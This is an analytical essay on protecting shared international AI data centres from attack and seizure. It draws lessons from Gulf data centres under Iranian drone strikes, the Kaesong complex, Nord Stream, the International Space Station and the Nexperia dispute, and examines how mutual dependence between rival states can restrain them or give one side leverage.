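Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran wanted to frighten investors away but failed. The Gulf still has cheap energy and governments willing to spend $30–50 billion on a gigawatt of computing. It is also much closer than the United States to users in South Asia and East Africa. A signal takes roughly 25–40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150–200 from the American east coast. Brookfield, a large investment company, confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar would go ahead. Soliman also notes that some American technology companies had decided to wait and see.

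Air defences had performed well by ordinary military standards. By 6 May, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones got through. Soliman takes the overall success rate of about 95% as evidence that defending AI data centres is feasible.

That conclusion is too optimistic for a single valuable site. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others, a raid by 20 drones has about a 64% chance of at least one hit. With 60 drones, the chance is about 95%. Iran launched enough drones for more than 80 raids of that size. These figures cover the whole war, so a site with its own defences might do considerably better, and one hit may not disable a large campus. But an attacker can concentrate its drones on one target, while a national air defence has to protect the whole country.

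Spreading the chips across several sites can help more of them survive an attack. If an attacker sends 100 drones at a single site, at least one will almost certainly hit. If there are ten sites and the attacker sends ten drones to each, each site has about a 60% chance of escaping completely, so on average six would be untouched. If the attacker sent all 100 drones at one site instead, the partners would still have the other nine.

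The UAE seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In September Reuters reported that the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The Straits Times attributes this to four of six people familiar with the plans. Officials were considering underground halls, and possibly caverns in the northern and eastern mountains for the most sensitive data. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment. It probably includes blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling as well. The first phase would continue at the original site with some extra protection, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the specifics were under continuous review.

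Soliman seems right that the attacks did not end the Gulf's AI plans, and the redesign follows much of Soliman's advice about distributed sites and hardened buildings. But Iran put AWS's Bahrain region out of service for at least six months and made its neighbour reconsider a campus still under construction. For shared compute, the damage to existing sites matters more than investors' long-term confidence. If the chips at a joint site are destroyed, the partners lose what was supposed to restrain them, even if someone builds a better site later.

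The Emirati plan would also not make seizure any harder. Ten sites in one country are much harder to bomb than one, but that country's government can still send police to all of them. Seizure becomes harder only if the sites are in several countries.

### Why protection and vulnerability conflict

Almost everything that protects a shared site from outsiders would also protect it from the partners if the host seized it. A data hall inside a mountain is as safe from a partner's missile as from an Iranian one. The host's soldiers usually operate the air defences, and backup generators keep the chips running if a partner cuts off the electricity. But a building that partners can easily destroy is also an easy target for everyone else.

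Shared compute at a few large sites is easy for inspectors to watch and for a member to attack. Compute scattered across many sites can survive an outsider's attack, but a member would then need a long bombing campaign to stop a project that had become dangerous.

One option is to harden the building against drones and rely on a shared off-switch, whose keys only the members hold, to stop the chips. If the host defeats that switch, though, its partners will have helped pay for a fortified building they cannot get into.

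Partners in an AI project could also limit its defences, allowing enough interceptors to stop a few dozen drones but not a large attack by a major military power. The limit would have to rise as drones got cheaper. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a similar limit in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed each only a small number of interceptors so that neither could escape the other's retaliation. The precedent is discouraging, however, because the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

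Distance can also put a site beyond the reach of most outsiders while leaving it within reach of the strongest members. The United States, China and Russia have missiles that can reach almost anywhere, while most regional powers and armed groups do not. A site in northern Canada or central Australia would be far safer from Iran than one in Abu Dhabi, but no safer from China. Smaller members would lose the ability to strike the site, though many never had it. Distance does not protect a site completely. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases as far away as Siberia with drones it had smuggled into Russia in trucks.

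A hardened, remote site with a shared off-switch seems better than a deliberately fragile one for a partnership that includes nuclear powers. A threat to bomb a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia is already hard to believe, so the partners would give up little by making the site harder to bomb. The case for fragility is stronger if the host is a small country without nuclear weapons, because its partners could threaten a strike more credibly, although its neighbours could too.

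### Kaesong: one site, two enemies

No one has tested whether governments would spare a shared data centre because they have a stake in it. The Kaesong industrial complex, just inside North Korea, is one of the closest parallels.

South Korean companies began production at the Kaesong Industrial Complex in North Korea in 2004, using North Korean workers and electricity from the South. By 2015 more than 120 companies employed about 54,000 North Koreans there, and the South Korean government put the North's income from the complex that year at about $120 million. The companies owned the machines, but the North Korean government controlled the land and the gates, much as a state hosting a data centre would control the site even if a rival owned the chips.

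The Kaesong complex survived two serious crises in 2010. First, a South Korean warship sank, killing 46 sailors, and an international investigation led by the South blamed a North Korean torpedo. Seoul banned most trade with the North but exempted Kaesong. Later that year North Korean artillery killed four people on a South Korean island, and the factories kept working. Seoul's exemption is probably the best evidence here that a government will spare a shared site, though it protected the site only from sanctions, not from military attack.

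In April 2013, a few weeks after its third nuclear test, North Korea stopped South Koreans from entering the Kaesong industrial complex and withdrew all its own workers. The last seven South Korean staff stayed until early May while the two sides settled unpaid wages and taxes. Before the complex reopened that September, the two governments promised that political events would never again interrupt its work.

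The promise lasted about two and a half years. On 10 February 2016, after the North conducted another nuclear test and launched a rocket, South Korea announced that it was closing the complex so that the income could not pay for weapons. The next day the North expelled the remaining 280 or so South Koreans, letting them take only personal belongings, and froze the companies' property. Seoul cut off the electricity that night and later compensated the companies for part of their losses. It has since accused the North of operating some of the factories without permission, which suggests that cutting the power did not idle the machines permanently.

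Each government had closed the complex once, and both times private companies bore much of the loss. This supports the earlier point that a stake restrains a government only if the people making the decision care about losing it. Leaders in Pyongyang valued the nuclear programme more than the wages, and leaders in Seoul valued punishing the programme more than keeping some clothing and electronics factories.

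Staff at a shared data centre could also be detained, as one South Korean was at Kaesong in 2009. North Korea held him for more than four months, accusing him of criticising its government, though the South Koreans working there in 2013 and 2016 got out safely. A country would have a strong reason not to bomb a rival's site while its own engineers were there, so the rival would have a reason to keep them there in a crisis. Evacuating them could look like preparation for an attack. The partners should therefore agree beforehand that staff may leave at any time, and rotate them often enough that a few departures do not cause alarm.

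In June 2020 North Korea blew up the liaison office at Kaesong, which the South had paid to renovate. The office had opened in 2018 for talks between the two governments, but the South Korean staff had left in January 2020 because of the pandemic. When the North destroyed it, nobody from the South was inside and the Kaesong factories were no longer bringing in wages, so the North had little to lose. A state has little reason to spare a shared site it no longer benefits from, even if the building and its contents are still worth a great deal to its partner.

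### Nord Stream: many owners and no guard

Joint ownership did not protect Nord Stream 1, a gas pipeline that runs from Russia to Germany. Russia's Gazprom owned 51% of the company behind it, and German, Dutch and French energy companies owned the rest. On 26 September 2022, explosions on the Baltic seabed wrecked both lines of Nord Stream 1 and one of the two lines of Nord Stream 2, which Gazprom owned alone.

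German prosecutors suspect a group of Ukrainians of sabotaging the Nord Stream pipelines. Ukraine's government denies involvement, but Ukraine had no share in the pipelines and had long opposed them because they let Russia sell gas to Europe without sending it through Ukraine. Neither pipeline was delivering gas at the time, because Russia had stopped deliveries through Nord Stream 1 a few weeks earlier and Nord Stream 2 had never entered service. The Western owners therefore had little income left to defend, and no country had soldiers guarding the pipes.

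Prosecution has been slow. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without charging anyone. In October 2025 a Polish court refused to hand over one Ukrainian suspect to Germany. The following month, more than three years after the explosions, Italy extradited another, who denies involvement. Prosecution at this pace is far too slow to deter an attack on a shared data centre if AI were advancing quickly.

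## When mutual dependence restrains and when it becomes leverage

Russia stopped sending gas through Nord Stream 1 in 2022, a few weeks before explosions damaged the pipeline. Supporters of the pipeline had hoped that Germany's need for gas and Russia's need for customers would keep the two countries on reasonable terms. But Russia could close the valves in a day, while Germany needed months to arrange other supplies. High prices on Russia's other sales also made up for much of the income it lost that year. Rival states that shared an AI facility would depend on each other for chips, repairs and electricity, among other things. Any of these dependencies could restrain both states or let one blackmail the other.

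### Who can stop first, and who can replace the other sooner

Two partners are mutually dependent if each supplies something the other needs, both can cut the other off about equally fast, and both would take about equally long to find another supplier. Their dependence is one-sided if one of them can cut off supply or find another supplier sooner. Stockpiles also affect the balance, because they delay the harm from a cutoff.

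Whether mutual dependence restrains both sides or gives one of them leverage can depend on how long a dispute lasts. Suppose a host supplies electricity to a partner's chips, and the partner supplies the host with spare parts. The host has a year's stock of parts and would need three years to make its own. In a six-month dispute, the partner loses all its computing and the host loses nothing. In a three-year dispute, the host would also go without parts for two years. A crisis over AI might last only a few months, so negotiators who judge the balance over three years could miss the host's leverage.

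### Watching and cutting off

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that governments can gain leverage from control over network hubs as well as from dependence between pairs of countries. Banks, internet companies and manufacturers tend to route their business through a few hubs because one central service is cheaper and more useful than many separate ones. A hub is then hard to replace because its users would all have to move together. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch everyone. It can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

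To use a hub as leverage, a government needs both authority over it and domestic laws that let the government give the necessary orders. With its allies, the United States could monitor users of SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers, and cut them off. It could also monitor much of the internet's traffic through American companies, but as of 2019 it had no domestic institutions for cutting whole countries off from the internet.

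A shared AI facility would have at least six hubs. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Hub | Who usually controls it | How soon a cut-off hurts | What the controller can watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Chip companies and the governments that license exports | A year or more, as the old chips fall behind | How fast the site is growing |
| Repairs and spare parts | The chips' makers | Weeks to months, as chips fail | How heavily the site uses its machines |
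| Software updates | The chips' makers and other software companies | Months, or at once if an update disables something | Which versions are running, and perhaps activity logs |
| Electricity | The host | Seconds, or days if there are generators | Power use, which can reveal a large training run |
| Cloud accounts | The company that operates the site | Minutes | Who is using how many chips |
| Payments | Banks and the governments that regulate them | Days to weeks | Suppliers, wages and customers |

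At a site with Nvidia chips and an American operator, American companies would control most of what the site depends on, and Washington could give those companies orders. A Chinese partner could stop very little at the site in return. China's leverage is further up the supply chain, and it used its near-monopolies in critical minerals to retaliate during the tariff war (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*). But the operator can close an account in minutes, while a mineral shortage reaches a data centre only after several manufacturers have used up their stocks.

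Inside access can prevent false alarms if both states have it. But if only one state can see the electricity meter and the list of users, that state knows when its rival is weakest.

### The International Space Station

The International Space Station is probably the best example of rivals building something that neither could easily run alone. Its Russian segment has the main engines, which raise the station's orbit after drag from the thin air lowers it and move the station out of the way of debris. Russian cargo ships bring the fuel. The American segment supplies most of the electricity, including much of what the Russians use, and has the gyroscopes that keep the station pointing the right way. When the gyroscopes reach their limit, the Russian thrusters have to help. From 2011, when the United States retired its space shuttles, until 2020, only Russia's Soyuz capsules could carry crews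 to the station.

Russia had the stronger position on the International Space Station when it annexed Crimea in 2014. NASA suspended most other contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. After the United States imposed sanctions, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin suggested that NASA send its astronauts up by trampoline. In May he said that Russia would refuse to keep operating the station beyond 2020, and that the Russian segment could function without the American one but not the other way round. But the Soyuz flights continued, and in 2015 Russia agreed to stay until 2024.

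After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked who would stop the International Space Station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. An American astronaut still came home on a Soyuz in March as planned. In July, Rogozin's successor said Russia would leave the station after 2024, but NASA and Roscosmos also agreed that month to keep carrying each other's crews.

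Russia's threats to let the International Space Station fall were easy to make, but carrying them out would have badly hurt Russia. It had cosmonauts on board and nowhere else to send them, so losing the station would have halted its human spaceflight programme for years. It also couldn't have limited the damage to the Americans, because both segments would have come down together.

The balance has since moved towards the United States. SpaceX began carrying crews in 2020, an American cargo ship raised the station's orbit in 2022, and a SpaceX capsule with extra engines has done so since 2025. Russia still needs American electricity, but it plans to start launching its own station in 2028, which would reduce that need.

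Despite this shift, the two countries agreed in July 2026 to operate the station through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026), which also reports recent strain between the agencies over air leaks. In August 2025 the current head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, was still giving 2028 as the end date. In October 2026 he said that operating until 2030 implied bringing the station down in 2031 or 2032, according to RIA Novosti's *Баканов прокомментировал просьбу США о продлении работы МКС* (2026). First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov told Russia's upper house that the partners were discussing whether to continue to 2032, according to Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026).

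The station is good evidence that mutual dependence can survive threats, sanctions and a major war. It is much weaker evidence that mutual dependence can prevent seizure, because neither government would gain power over the other by taking the station. A project close to building a superintelligence would be far more tempting to seize.

### Could an AI project need both sides?

The closest equivalent for AI would be to split the model. A language model passes text through a long series of layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. The United States could hold the weights for the first half of the layers and China those for the second half, so neither would have a complete model.

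The distance would make the model slow to use. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token would have to pass through both halves. Light takes about 0.05 seconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so a round trip takes at least 0.1 seconds and a user could receive at most about ten tokens per second. An AI agent that had to write 300,000 tokens to finish a task would spend over eight hours waiting for signals to travel through the cable. The chips could serve other users in the meantime, so the facility's total output would fall less than the speed of any single task.

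Training might cope better, because the chips can work on one batch of text while another crosses the ocean. If the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days and each token required sending 32 kilobytes in each direction, the traffic would average about 0.9 terabits per second, which a modern undersea cable can carry. A real system would have more delays than this estimate allows for, but the idea does not look impossible. DiLoCo, a training method from Google DeepMind, greatly reduces the traffic by letting distant sites work separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. However, each site then keeps a full copy of the model, so neither side needs the other to run it.

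Secrecy is a bigger problem. Both sides would have to know how the model is built, and the numbers crossing the border would carry information about what users had typed. Researchers have recovered much of the original text from similar numbers, so neither government would want to use the model for military work. Each side could also record the inputs and outputs of the other's half and train a substitute to imitate it, which would probably take much less time than starting again. An outsider could also stop the whole project by cutting the cable.

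Splitting the physical upkeep of a data centre would sacrifice less speed and reveal less. One side might supply spare chips and the other pumps for cooling and batteries for backup power, and neither would need to see the model. But the dependence lasts only if the parts wear out and need replacing. A country that delivers a large transformer has leverage until engineers install it, and then hardly any for decades. The International Space Station needs a continual supply of fuel, so the United States still depended on Russia long after the Russian segment was in orbit.

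### Nexperia: two halves of a chip company

Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips such as the diodes and transistors cars use by the hundred. Its factories in Hamburg and Manchester make wafers, thin discs that each hold many chips. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut up the wafers, then package and test the chips. Before the dispute over control of the company, the plant in Dongguan, China, handled about 70% of its shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The European operations could therefore withhold wafers, while the Chinese operations could withhold finished chips.

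On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions because it feared that the company's owner, Wingtech, was moving technology and production to China. A week later a Dutch court suspended Wingtech's founder as Nexperia's chief executive. China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants on 4 October, and late that month Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to its plant in Dongguan.

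China's ban hurt sooner because carmakers usually keep only a few weeks' stock of such cheap parts, and getting approval for substitutes can take months. By the end of October, Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. Nexperia's Chinese business, by contrast, said it had enough stock to last beyond the end of the year. In November, China began exempting exports for civilian use and the Dutch government suspended its order, but the court's measures remained.

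The Chinese business then set about replacing the European wafers. Its head told Yicai in September 2026 that it began looking for alternatives in the last quarter of 2025, introduced Chinese wafers by the end of March, and gradually reached early production in July and August. The head expected its three main product lines to need no foreign supplies by the end of 2026. The head has an obvious reason to sound confident, but if the account is roughly right, the wafer cut-off lost most of its force in little more than a year. Some of the new products are cheaper than the old ones, because the Chinese wafers are larger and each yields more than twice as many chips.

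As of September neither half had access to the other's factories, and the court dispute has grown since. Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and others, partly for building a separate supply chain in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Wingtech denies the allegations. In November the Dutch court imposed new restrictions, with penalties of up to €300 million, but Wingtech said the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). The officials the court put in charge are looking for investors. They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech still owns Nexperia but cannot get its wafers,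 much as Iran kept its shares in Eurodif without receiving any uranium.

The two halves of Nexperia depended on each other, but this restrained neither the Dutch nor the Chinese government. Much of the harm fell on carmakers in other countries, which made it easier for officials in The Hague and Beijing to escalate. Either side could also cut off the other without immediately shutting its own factories. On the space station, neither partner could cut off the other without immediately disrupting its own operations.

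### The American letter on choosing sides

It may be hard to find a neutral third country to host a shared project's hubs if countries must choose between American and Chinese AI coalitions. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the United States was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they could not belong to both. The American coalition, Pax Silica, tries to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. It has about two dozen members and is not legally binding. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the Chinese coalition, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026).

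State Department officials addressed the draft letter to the 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI in June. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote, without mentioning China. Stanciuc notes that the draft was undated and that Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change.

In September, Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) described Kazakhstan as the only country in both groups. Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), and then joined WAICO, the Chinese group. Kazakh officials seemed reluctant to give up either, as did officials in Uzbekistan, which had joined only WAICO but wanted closer ties with the United States (IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling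 flat*).

Washington went further with a smaller group in November, when the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) names the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. They agreed to protect goods, software and know-how, as well as ports, communications, energy supplies and the digital systems that run them, according to Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026). The list covers most of what a shared data centre would need from its host.

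This makes it harder to find a neutral host or custodian. Kazakhstan looks like one of the better candidates because it already guards the international reserve of nuclear fuel and has ties to both AI groups, but Washington objected to those double ties. Qatar, Singapore and the UAE have money or computing experience, but they have now signed an American declaration, and the UAE had earlier agreed to cut its AI ties with China to get American chips. Beijing would have reason to ask whose orders they would follow in a crisis. China could also put pressure on third countries, because it is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to The Times of Central Asia.

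Two custodians, one from each group, could avoid this problem if both had to agree before releasing anything. The Algiers escrow divided its work between Algeria and a British bank for similar reasons. Washington and Beijing could also name a single custodian and exempt it in writing from both groups' rules. Either government could withdraw the exemption later, but doing so would at least give public warning.

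### Can leverage restrain without inviting blackmail?

Shared control gives each partner a way to threaten the other. A group with an off-switch, for example, could refuse to send its messages. One reply is that leverage restrains both sides when both hold it. In Farrell and Newman's summary, the political scientist Joseph Nye argues that states with entangled economies and information systems are less likely to launch cyberattacks that would also damage the attacker. Farrell and Newman object that global networks tend to be lopsided and to stay that way.

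The space station case supports Nye, but the Nexperia case doesn't. Leverage on both sides seems to restrain governments when using it would immediately hurt the government that uses it. It restrains them less when the harm falls on others, as it did on car factories in other countries in the Nexperia case.

A more practical reply is to keep stockpiles and find second suppliers, so that a threat to stop deliveries has less force. This reduces blackmail, but it also weakens the restraint, usually sooner. Suppose a host needs spare parts from its partner. Without them, the host would lose 10 a month, and replacing the supplier would take 24 months. If the host seized the shared facility, it would gain 150 and lose 50 in other ways, so the threat of losing the parts must be worth more than 100 to deter it. The partner might also threaten to withhold the parts unless the host makes a trade concession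 that would lose it 30.

| Host's stock of parts | Cost of a cut-off | Would the host seize the facility? | Would it rather make the concession than lose the parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | No | Yes |
| 6 months | 180 | No | Yes |
| 16 months | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| 22 months | 20 | Yes | No |

Once the host has 14 months of stock, dependence no longer restrains it from seizing the facility, but it can comfortably ignore blackmail only with more than 21 months. Between those levels, it is free to seize the facility but still open to blackmail. A second supplier has the same effect as a larger stock. If one could take over in 10 months, a host with six months of stock would lose only 40 from a cut-off and would seize the facility.

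Whether a threat to cut off parts is believable depends on what the supplier would lose by carrying it out. Suppose the host pays for the parts with computing time at the shared facility, worth 15 a month to the supplier, and stops paying if deliveries stop. If the host has six months of stock, the supplier would lose 90 before the host ran out of parts, all for a concession worth perhaps 30, so the host can refuse the demand. But if the host has already seized the facility and ended the payments, the supplier loses nothing more by stopping deliveries, so the threat is believable. This arrangement would make small, routine threats unattractive, but it would not prevent blackmail over something the supplier values at several hundred, such as a disputed island.

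The stock must also run out before a state could benefit from a seizure, so the partners would have to limit the stock's size, let inspectors count it, and lower the limit as AI research sped up.

A kind of dependence is useful, then, if the host would lose more than it gained by seizing the machines, and the supplier would lose too much by using the dependence for ordinary blackmail. Spare parts and repairs can meet both conditions if the supplier receives computing time in return and the host has only a small stock of parts. Maintenance that the supplier's own machines at the site also need can meet them too, because withholding it would hurt the supplier, as withholding the Russian engines on the space station would have hurt Russia.

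Cloud accounts and payments are easy to use for blackmail, because whoever controls them can cut off one user in minutes with little harm to itself. Electricity is too, unless the partners wire the building so that the host cannot cut power to a partner's chips without stopping its own. That wiring would make blackmail harder, but it would not restrain a host that had seized the building and wanted everything running. Dependence on engineers' skills may restrain a host today, but AI systems could learn to do much of the engineers' work. Withholding new chips takes effect too slowly for everyday blackmail, and also too slowly to deter a seizure by a host that expects to win the AI race within a year.
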